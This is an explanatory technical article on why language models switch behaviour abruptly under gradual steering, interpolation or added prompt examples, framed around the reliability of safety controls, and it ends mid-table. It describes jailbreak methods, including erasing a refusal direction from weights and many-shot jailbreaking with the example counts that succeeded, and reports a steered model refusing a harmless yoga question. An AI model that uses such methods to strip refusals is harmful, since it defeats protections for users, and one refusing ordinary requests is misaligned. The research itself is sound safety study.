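# Abrupt behavioral changes in language models when prompts, activations or weights are varied gradually

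## What is varied and what counts as an abrupt change

An abrupt behavioral change in a language model is a switch that happens within a narrow range while someone gradually varies an input or an internal quantity. For example, an experimenter might take a model that refuses a dangerous request and move its internal state in steps toward the state that a harmless request produces. The model may still refuse at a quarter of the way and at half, then start answering just past the middle. Researchers have looked for such switches by rewording prompts, editing a model's intermediate calculations and blending the weights of two models. They have also found many cases where the change is smooth. This matters for AI safety because several proposed safety measures are controls that an operator can turn up or down. Relying on such a control usually means accepting the monotonic-control assumption,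 which is that turning up the control never reduces the intended effect on any input in the working range.

### From text to probabilities

Large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026) work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. In a small model such as Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, this list has 896 numbers.

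The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in Qwen2-0.5B. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads the vector at each token position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on a vector x as two additions:

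x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The model's intermediate vectors are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP blocks. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt.

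After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and a high one spreads it out. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random from these probabilities. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest logit. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

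### Refusal and how researchers score it

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer anyway, usually by transforming the request, for example by appending a suffix that tells the model how to begin its reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide the scoring into a set of base requests, a transformation, and a judge that marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a search for set phrases or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound because the judges, requests or ways of counting differ. For example, one experimenter may allow a single try per request while another picks the best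 of many.

The refusal rate can mean either the share of different prompts that a model declines or the share of repeated replies to one prompt that are refusals. These two rates can differ because a model's treatment of a single prompt can vary from run to run. The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, since a nonsensical reply neither refuses nor helps. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (weights), 20 times each at various temperatures, and had a judge label every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

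### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

A steering vector is a fixed direction that an operator adds to the residual stream to strengthen or weaken a behavior. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes one made from two prompts. The researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a number, and added the result while the model was processing a different text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with text calling the reader beautiful.

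Averaging over many prompts gives a less accidental direction. To find one for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the positions just after the instruction. The steering vector at a given layer and position is the difference of means:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

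This yields one candidate for each combination of layer and position. They kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts, and called it the refusal direction. To use it they replaced x with x + r at the layer it came from, at all token positions. With a steering strength m in front, the general form is

x′ = x + m·r

so that m = 0 leaves the model alone and m = 1 is the intervention they ran. They also tried erasing the direction, by subtracting from every activation whatever part of it lies along r.

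In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing r made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. These results show that r controls refusal at the settings tried, but the experiment did not measure what happens between m = 0 and m = 1.

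Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing the weights. The attack success rate depended heavily on the set-up. For the edited Llama-2 7B, it was 22.6% with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

### Four things an experimenter can vary

Most gradual variation in this field follows a straight line between a starting point A and an end point B:

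A + α(B − A)

The interpolation coefficient α runs from 0, which gives A, to 1, which gives B. The points in between depend on what A and B are.

**Activations.** Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of each prompt, giving activations A and B. They then replaced A with a blend of A and B and ran the remaining layers as usual, repeating this for 50 values of α, which sets the proportions of the blend. An activation plateau is a range of α over which the output hardly changes.

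At almost every α, the blended activation is one that no real prompt produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved the corresponding result for steering, that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly equaling one that some prompt produces. The same intuition applies to blends. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so real prompts produce only finitely many activations, while the line from A to B contains infinitely many. The later layers still turn a blended activation into an output, but a switch at α = 0.6 does not by itself imply that any real prompt lies close to the point where the output switches.

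**Steering strength.** Raising the steering strength m also moves activations along a straight line, and interpolation is in effect steering with the vector B − A at strength α. But interpolation stops at B, a state the model reaches on some prompt, whereas m has no natural endpoint. If m is too large, the output collapses, meaning it breaks down into repetition or nonsense. The same m is also a different-sized push in every model, so without a correction, a switch at m = 4 in one model and m = 8 in another is weak evidence about which resists steering better. *Your LLM, Your Style* corrects for this by dividing the strength by a scale factor for the steered layer, which puts seven models on one scale.

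**Weights.** An experimenter can blend two models with the same architecture by combining their corresponding weights. The result is a complete model that takes any prompt and needs no intervention while it runs. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended base models, which have learned only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Some of the blends were more accurate than both original models, and 0.5 was a good default for the blending coefficient α. Their main results follow a slightly curved path between the two models, but straight-line blends showed the same pattern. Performance dropped severely when α went past 1.

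Blending works this well only between models that share some of their training. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the error of the blended weights rises above the average error of the two models. Two models have linear mode connectivity if there is no significant barrier on the straight line between them. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on this property to blend an ordinary chat model with a version trained to reason at length. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points out that models trained independently from scratch often have a severe barrier at the midpoint. Sharing the early part of training usually removes this barrier.

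**Prompts** can only be varied in discrete steps, though a user could type every intermediate version. An experimenter can replace words one at a time, add examples or gradually soften a request, but there is no text halfway between "very" and "in". The formula therefore does not apply, and steps cannot be made arbitrarily small. Experiments can show at most that a small edit made a large difference.

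### Reading a response curve

A response curve plots a measure of behavior against the quantity being varied. The table gives invented curves for two models that both refuse 90% of a set of requests at α = 0 and 10% at α = 1.

| α | Refusal rate, Model P | Refusal rate, Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 50% |
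| 0.6 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |

The switching point is the value of α at which behavior is halfway between its two levels, here a refusal rate of 50%. Model P reaches this rate at α = 0.6 and Model Q at α = 0.5. The transition width is the range of α over which behavior goes from 10% to 90% of its total change. Refusal falls by 80 percentage points in total, so the width is measured from the α where refusal is 82% to the α where it is 18%. This range is 0.5 to 0.7 for Model P, a width of 0.2, and 0.1 to 0.9 for Model Q, a width of 0.8.

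Any straight line from α = 0 to α = 1 has a width of 0.8, so that number is a useful reference value for a change that is not abrupt at all. Both definitions apply only to curves that settle at two levels and cross between them once. A curve that falls and then recovers has more than one halfway point, so a single switching point would misdescribe it.

### Jumps, steep slopes and corners

People use "discontinuous" for both true jumps and steep but continuous changes. At a true jump, the output changes by at least a fixed amount, however small the step in α, the quantity being varied. In a steep continuous change, the change in output can be made as small as desired by taking a small enough step. The two can look identical on a plot. For example, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−k(α − 0.6))) rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range of about 4.4/k. With k = 1,000 that range is only 0.0044, so an experimenter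 testing 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1 would find one output near 0 and the next near 1, and would need a finer grid to see the slope.

A change of slope is milder than a jump. The curve stays connected but has a corner where its steepness changes. Networks built from straight-line pieces consist of vast numbers of flat-sided regions that meet at such corners. These corners are too common to explain the abrupt changes in behavior discussed here. Between two dissimilar prompts, Janiak and colleagues typically saw one sharp change in the output of Qwen2-0.5B, while hundreds or thousands of its internal gates changed sign.

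The next-token probabilities of a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, cannot change discontinuously. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final activations of a standard transformer are a real-analytic function of its weights and input embeddings. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is continuous and has derivatives of every order. Softmax is also real-analytic, so the probabilities are too. The same holds when an activation is blended or steered, because the layers after it are built from the same parts. No plateau is perfectly flat either, because a real-analytic function that is constant on any stretch of a line is constant along the whole line.

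The theorem assumes smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside the MLP) and exact arithmetic. Replacing a smooth function with one like ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, adds corners but no jumps. Computers round numbers, which does add jumps, but these are tiny in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A function this smooth can still change steeply.

Mixture-of-experts models are different. Each of their layers holds many alternative blocks, the experts, and a gate computes a score z_i for each and runs only the k highest. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write the layer's output as Σ G_i(x)E_i(x), where E_i is the output of expert i and

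G_i(x) = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j in the top k} exp(z_j)

for the selected experts, and zero for the rest. As long as the same experts stay selected, the output varies smoothly. When the scores of a selected expert a and an unselected expert b tie and then cross, b replaces a at once. Its weight at that moment is the weight a had, so the output jumps by G_a(x)·(E_b(x) − E_a(x)). The jump is real, but it is small if the two experts compute similar things or carry little weight. Blending weights can trigger it as well as blending activations, since top-k selection is also discontinuous in the gate's own parameters, as *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) shows.

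In any model, dense or not, the greedily chosen token can change abruptly. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so when the top two logits are nearly equal, a tiny change can reverse their order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a swap between two runs of one model on the same question, where only the computing set-up differed. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

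A model's tokens can change without its behavior changing. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the programs that models wrote when run in two 16-bit number formats. Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same text in both formats on only 26.2% of the tasks, but the result of running the code was the same on 97.6%.

The choice of decoding method therefore affects the shape a refusal curve can take. Under greedy decoding, a single prompt is either refused or not, so its curve can only stay flat or jump. If 100 prompts switch from refusal at different values of α, their average falls in steps of one percentage point and may look smooth. Under sampling, a prompt's chance of refusal is the total probability of all replies that count as refusals, where each reply's probability is a product of token probabilities. In a dense model with a cap on reply length,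 this total varies continuously with α, but a scoring rule that converts a graded measure into a yes or no can still make the reported result jump.

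## Why a smooth network can switch suddenly

The token probabilities of a dense model vary smoothly with α, so any sudden switch in them is a steep but continuous change. The softmax can produce such a change by turning modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. Successive layers can also amplify a difference, and generated text can amplify it further when it is fed back into the model as input.

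### Two competing tokens

Suppose that only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", have a realistic chance of starting the reply to a dangerous request. Let Δ be the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry". With two tokens, the softmax formula simplifies to

p(Sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)) = sigmoid(Δ/T)

This probability is 10% when Δ/T = −2.20 (minus the natural logarithm of 9) and 90% when Δ/T = 2.20. Δ must therefore rise by 4.39·T to cover the transition. If Δ rises by s for each unit of α, then

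transition width = 4.39·T / s

In an invented example where Δ = 12α − 6, the logit for "Sorry" is 6 higher than the logit for "Sure" at α = 0 and 6 lower at α = 1. The difference changes at a constant rate in between.

| Temperature | p(Sure) at α = 0.45 | p(Sure) at α = 0.55 | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.037 |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0 (a step) |

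The switching point is 0.5 in every row, because Δ is zero there at any temperature. Cooling only narrows the transition around it.

The formula predicts a sharp switch only when the logit difference changes by many times T between the two endpoints. With Δ = 2α − 1 and T = 1, the probability rises only from 27% to 73%, and the width is 0.78, almost the same as for a straight line.

It also matters whether Δ really changes at a constant rate. It does if the experimenter blends the logits themselves. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out that the softmax then gives a weighted geometric average of the two original distributions. At T = 1 this is

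p_α(v) ∝ p_A(v)^(1−α) · p_B(v)^α

rather than the ordinary average (1−α)·p_A(v) + α·p_B(v). A blend made earlier in the network still has to pass through nonlinear layers, which can bend Δ into almost any smooth curve. The Bayesian model in the next section also works with log-odds, but derives them from evidence in the prompt.

Finally, the formula describes one token, while refusal is a property of a whole reply. Programs apply the temperature to each token separately. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy model with two symbols in which raising the temperature this way can make whole texts less varied. The table therefore cannot simply be extended to complete replies, because lowering the temperature always sharpens a choice between two fixed logits but does not necessarily sharpen the refusal rate.

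### Layers that compound

A small amplification in each layer can add up. Imagine a network that passes a single number between 0 and 1 through four layers, each of which squares its odds. The odds of x are x/(1 − x), so an input of 0.45 has odds of 0.82. Two nearby inputs develop like this:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below half | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
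| Just above half | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Each layer squares the odds, which doubles their logarithm, so four layers multiply the log-odds by 16. The transition from 10% to 90% takes up half of the input range after one layer and 7% after four.

This toy map is only an illustration, since real transformer layers do not square odds and they act on vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The chain rule still applies, so the slope of a stack of layers is the product of their slopes. If each of 24 layers stretches a difference by a factor of 1.2, together they stretch it by a factor of about 80. If each shrinks it to 0.8 of its size, less than half a percent is left. A network can do both, depending on where the input lies. In fact, an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1 has an average slope of 1, so any very steep section requires flatter ones elsewhere.

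Backour tested real networks on such blends by putting a mixture of two word embeddings into one slot of a question, such as a mixture of "lead" and "feather" in a question about whether something is heavy or light. At several depths, Backour measured how far the activation had moved from the state one word produces toward the state the other produces. A score of 1 means the activation kept the mixture's proportions exactly, and 0 means the network behaved like a hard threshold at one half.

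Across 1,000 such questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.82 after the first layer, 0.51 a quarter of the way through the layers and 0.33 at the end. Networks with the same architecture but random weights ended at 0.73 on average, so most of the sharpening came from training. The sharpening was also stronger in larger models, with final scores falling from 0.63 for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 0.13 for the 27-billion-parameter one. In another test, Backour blended three words for things of different colors, with half the weight on the red one, and asked for the color. The prediction was 99.5% red, rather than the 50% that would match the blend.

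In Google's Gemma-4-E4B, however, some stretches of layers partly undid the earlier sharpening. The score dropped to 0.39 a quarter of the way through the layers, rose to 0.54 at the middle and ended at 0.48. The comparison with random weights also does not show which aspect of training is responsible. Experiments that blend the activations of whole prompts, covered in a later section, find plateaus and trace them largely to the MLP blocks.

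### Feedback through generated text

A model chooses each token based on the ones it has already generated, so one early choice can determine the rest of a reply. If "Sure" and "Sorry" are equally likely and each settles what follows, about half of the sampled replies will comply fully and the rest will refuse fully. This feedback makes individual replies more extreme, but it does not necessarily make the response curve steeper, because the share of compliant replies still equals the probability of "Sure".

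The situation changes if the model reads back a blend of both tokens instead of one. Some experimental reasoning methods do this in order to keep several lines of thought open. One of them, Soft Thinking, feeds the model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Backour analyzed a simplified version with two tokens, A and B. Let u be the share of A minus the share of B, so that u runs from −1 (all B) to 1 (all A). If the layers preserve blends perfectly, one step of feedback gives

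u(next) = tanh((b + L·u) / 2)

The coupling L is half the difference between the log-odds of A over B after the model reads A and after it reads B. The term b is a bias common to both cases. When b = 0 and u is small, each step multiplies u by about L/2, so u grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2. With L = 4, a blend that is 55% A becomes 60%, 69%, 82% and then 93% A, and settles near 98%. With L = 1, the same blend drifts back to 50%, and A's initial lead disappears.

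In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, the measured coupling was above 2 most of the time. When Backour artificially reduced the coupling, amplification changed to fading close to the predicted value. This shows that softmax feedback can create a switch even if every layer is linear in the blend.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied the loop with the complete network included. A fixed prompt is followed by one slot that holds a vector x. The model computes its next-token probabilities, and the weighted average of all token embeddings e(v) replaces x:

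F(x) = Σ_v p(v)·e(v), where p = softmax(z(x)/T)

Repeating this soft-token map produces a sequence of vectors. Its derivative determines whether small differences grow from one step to the next. For models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, the derivative is

DF(x) = (1/T) · C(p) · J(x)

Here J(x) is the network's Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in x to the resulting change in the final activation. C(p) is the covariance of the token embeddings under the probabilities p. It is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings, and zero when one token has all the probability.

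With two tokens, the covariance is

C(p) = p(1 − p) · (e_A − e_B)(e_A − e_B)ᵀ

The factor p(1 − p)/T is also the slope of the sigmoid from the first example. At an exact tie, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor from 0.25 to 2.5, which makes the loop ten times as sensitive. If one token leads by a single logit, the same change reduces the factor from 0.20 to about 0.0005. At low temperature, the loop is therefore extremely sensitive near ties and very stable almost everywhere else.

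Jones ran the map in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. Depending on temperature and steering strength, the map either settled into a repeating loop of text or became chaotic. In the chaotic case, nearly identical starting points moved apart exponentially and no repeating cycle appeared. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

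The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Jones steered with a vector made from philosophical and neutral sentences. The steering strength m is relative to the length of a typical residual-stream vector, so m = 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long. At a temperature of about 0.70 and m = 0.0642, the most probable tokens repeated "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph. At m = 0.0652, they alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". Across strengths from 0.0625 to 0.0775 and various temperatures, about 30% of the settings were chaotic. However, when Jones ran a sample of these chaotic settings for 100,000 steps, roughly a quarter settled into loops.

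Steering increased sensitivity mainly through the covariance term, because it brought more tokens into competition. The philosophical content was not essential. Across a wider range of settings, three random vectors of the same length made 8 to 13% of the settings chaotic, compared with 7% for the philosophy vector.

Some of the switches were predictable in detail. At a temperature of about 0.77, a loop that repeats "is it" disappears at m = 0.0628, where it merges with an unstable loop. Just beyond this value, the system still lingers near the place where the loop used to be. If ε is the distance past the disappearance and u is now the position along the critical direction, one trip around the former loop changes u by approximately

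u(next) = u + a·ε + b·u²

The coefficients a and b have the same sign here and are calculated from the network's derivatives, without fitting. Close to the disappearance, each trip moves the state very little, so the passage takes many trips. The formula predicted 144 trips at ε = 0.000003 and 14 at ε = 0.0001, and both counts were exactly right. Jones then used a continuous approximation to the formula to forecast the lengths of 48 more passages, at four new disappearance points, before running them. Of these forecasts, 42 were within one trip of the measured number, and the other six passages were 3 to 5% shorter than forecast.

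Unlike in ordinary text generation, the prompt in this system never grows, each new vector overwrites the last, and the model reads an average of tokens instead of one chosen token. When Jones replaced the exact average with the average of eight sampled tokens, the system lingered for 8 steps instead of 120. Jones also tested whether chaos in the loop predicts worse answers in normal use. On 4,000 multiplication problems, accuracy was 7 points lower for prompts with chaotic loops, but the gap vanished once the analysis accounted for problem difficulty. The experiments show that a small change in steering strength can qualitatively change what a real, trained network produces in a feedback loop. Whether this also happens in ordinary generation is an open question.

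An artificial loop may also produce a switch of its own. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly redrew each one from the model's predictions given its neighbors. Below a temperature of about 0.44, the ring froze into mostly line breaks. This transition depended on the set-up, although it looked like a precise property of the model. Adding one token that marks the beginning of a text cut the frozen share of the ring from 74% to 24% in the same model. To find out whether a result comes from the model or the set-up, Vera Zúñiga recommends changing each while keeping the other fixed. Jones's loops pass part of this test, since chaos appeared under every prompt tried, but the settings at which it appeared changed with the prompt.

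### Whether these switches are phase transitions

Papers on language models often call a sudden change a phase transition, a term from physics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the textbook meaning. An order parameter, a large-scale quantity that characterizes the state of a system, changes abruptly when a control parameter such as temperature crosses a threshold. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition and grows continuously from zero in a second-order transition, where fluctuations also become very large.

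For water, density can serve as the order parameter, since it jumps at the boiling point. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, and warn that finding a suitable quantity usually takes intuition and prior knowledge of the system. This is especially difficult for language models, which have so many possible internal states and outputs. They therefore looked for sudden changes in the whole distribution of outputs, which does not require choosing an order parameter first. If we already know that we want to study refusal, the refusal rate is a natural candidate. But an abrupt change in such a quantity is weak evidence of anything like boiling. Arnold and colleagues gave models the prompt "n is larger than 42. True or False?" with different integers for n. Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers changed sharply around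 42, as they should if the model can compare numbers. The paper counts this as a phase transition because it explicitly defines the term more broadly, as a sudden shift in qualitative behavior when a control parameter varies.

The stricter definition of a critical point requires singular behavior in an infinitely large system, as Kühn and Rosenow (2026) stress in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*. Averages over a finite system are finite sums of smooth terms, so they are smooth at any temperature above zero. A true singularity can appear only as the size goes to infinity. Demonstrating one means showing that the change keeps getting sharper, or that some quantity keeps growing, as the system gets larger.

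The most direct attempt to find a genuine singularity in language models treats the length of the text as the size of the system. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated texts at different temperatures with open models from the Pythia family, mainly the one with 160 million parameters. They labeled each word with its part of speech, summed the correlations between all pairs of positions, and divided the sum by the text length N. Below a temperature of about 1, where texts become repetitive, the result grew in proportion to N. Above it, where texts become incomprehensible, the result leveled off. If both trends continue as N grows without limit, the result becomes infinite below the threshold and stays finite above it, which is a genuine singularity. The pattern was absent at the start of training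 and appeared after about 100 steps. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, also report a transition to nonsense in Qwen2.5, at the same temperature in models of different sizes.

Power laws alone are poor evidence for a critical temperature. Nakaishi and colleagues found that correlations near the threshold decay as a power of distance, which physicists often take as a sign of a critical point. But Kühn and Rosenow built an artificial language from a fixed tree of grammar rules and found such power laws at every temperature they tested, with no temperature standing out. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a transition in a toy language model, but with power laws throughout a whole phase. The growth with N is better evidence, because Kühn and Rosenow found no comparable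 long-range order in their artificial language. Inferring a transition from this growth still requires extrapolating from finite texts.

Arnold and colleagues also saw Pythia's output change at an intermediate temperature, in replies of only ten tokens. They thought "crossover" might be a better name for this change, because they found a similar one in a basic model that draws each word by its frequency, regardless of the other words. Words in such a model don't interact, so they can't produce a collective transition.

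All of this evidence concerns temperature. For a switch from refusal to compliance along α or m, the large-system limit is an analogy. Backour measured stronger sharpening in larger models, which suggests such a limit, but a trend over a few model sizes does not establish one. Models from physics may still be useful without a limit, and a later section on jailbreaks discusses one based on spin glasses, which are disordered magnets.

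Hysteresis means that the switching point depends on the direction of travel. It is typical of first-order transitions, though small systems with feedback can also show it. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, gives a simple example in which a softmax chooses between two experts during training, and each choice makes the same choice more likely later. If y is the difference between the experts' scores, it changes over time as

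dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γ·y + h

where a is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate at which scores decay, and h is an outside preference for the first expert. When a is larger than 2γT, two stable states exist for small values of h. For example, with T = γ = 1 and a = 4, a slowly rising h switches the system to the first expert at h = 1.07, but a falling h only switches it back at h = −1.07. Between these values, the history decides which expert dominates.

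Hysteresis requires memory of earlier states, which the scores provide in Kiselev's model. A single pass through a language model with fixed weights has no such memory, so if each run starts afresh, the probabilities at a given α are the same whether α is going up or down. In the soft-token map, the current vector x serves as memory. Using computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds, Jones proved that two different stable loops, one repeating "is it" and the other "The existence", exist in Qwen2.5-0.5B at exactly the same temperature and steering strength. Jones also varied the settings step by step, starting each run from the end of the previous one, and tried several other starting points. Both families of loops appeared at about a fifth of the settings in the region studied, so the starting point can determine the text at those settings.

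In an ordinary conversation, the earlier messages could serve as the memory. A model that has already refused twice may keep refusing at a steering strength where it would have complied in a new conversation. One could test this by gradually raising m within one conversation, lowering it again, and comparing the values at which the behavior switches. The soft-token results make a difference between these values plausible but don't demonstrate it for ordinary generation.

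## A Bayesian model that predicts where behavior switches

The formula for two competing tokens gives the width of a transition only if we already know how the logit difference changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that also predicts where the switch happens when we vary the number of examples in the prompt, the steering strength m, or both. The model builds on a known pattern in how language models respond to long lists of examples.

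### Learning from many examples

In-context learning is a change in behavior caused by examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used it as an attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. Five exchanges had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tested adopt the harmful answers.

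The underlying trend was steady. For n examples, the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−d) + K

C sets the starting level, d sets how fast the model learns from examples, and K is a floor. In an invented case with C = 10, d = 0.8 and K = 0, P is 0.005% after one example, 4% after 4, 34% after 16, 70% after 64 and 89% after 256. On logarithmic axes the negative log-probability falls in a straight line, but the probability itself stays near zero at first and then climbs quickly.

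Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger d. Safety training made harmful replies less likely at the start but did not reduce d. Changing the format of the dialogue changed the starting level much more than the slope.

### From evidence to a switching point

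Bigelow and colleagues treat a language model as weighing a target concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, against its complement c′, which covers all other behavior. "Belief" here just means the probability assigned to c. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of c after some examples as a sum:

log odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

The first term, b, is the prior. It is negative for a persona that the language model rarely adopts on its own. The second term is the evidence. If every example fits the persona, each one adds the same amount of evidence against c′, so this term should grow in proportion to the number of examples N.

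Real language models learn more slowly than this. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example contributes A·n^(−d), a power law like the one above, with d between 0 and 1. Adding up N such contributions gives approximately

A·N^(1−d) / (1−d)

which we can write as γ·N^q, with q = 1 − d. If q is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. This discount is an empirical correction, since an ideal Bayesian observer of independent examples would not need it.

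The steering term comes from assuming that the log odds of the concept equal a weighted sum of the entries of an activation x, written w·x, plus a constant. Replacing x with x + m·r then adds m·(w·r) to the log odds. The factor w·r, called a from here on, is the same for every prompt, so steering shifts the log odds by a·m regardless of the examples. This has the same effect as changing the prior. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified network. In that network, steering shifts the logits linearly, which multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

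The complete model has four parameters:

log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^q

p(answer that fits the concept) = sigmoid(log odds)

Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives the switching point:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/q)

If b + a·m is already positive, the language model favors the concept before it sees any examples, so adding examples does not make it switch.

### A worked example

If the log odds are −6 + 2m + 1.5·√N, they reach zero at N* = [(6 − 2m)/1.5]², which is 16 at m = 0, about 7 at m = 1 and about 2 at m = 2. The table shows the probability of an answer that fits the concept.

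| Examples (N) | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |
| 9 | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 36 | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 99.995% |

Raising m from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log odds in every row. This raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples, 38 points with 16 examples, and about 0.2 points with 64. The effect varies because, as with the two competing tokens, the sigmoid is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. An operator who tests a steering vector only on short prompts could therefore conclude that it does nothing, even though the same strength has a large effect after 16 examples.

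The same is true of examples. At m = 0, going from 9 to 16 examples raises the probability from 18% to 50%, while going from 36 to 64 adds less than 5 percentage points.

Bigelow and colleagues call the regions on either side of N* phases, but in the formula the boundary between them is only where a smooth curve crosses 50%. At m = 0, the curve rises from 10% to 90% between about 6 and about 30 examples, which looks sudden mainly on a logarithmic axis.

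### Testing the predictions

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, one set for each persona. The personas express psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. "Yes" fits the persona on half of the questions, so a general tendency to answer yes would not count as adopting it. Bigelow and colleagues tried 25 values of N from 0 to 128 and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. At each setting, they calculated the probability of the persona's answer from the logits and averaged it over 100 random sets of examples.

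They then fitted the four parameters separately for each combination of dataset and language model, leaving out two or three neighboring strengths at a time and predicting the behavior there. These are the correlations between predicted and measured values:

| Language model | Probability of the persona's answer | Switching point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
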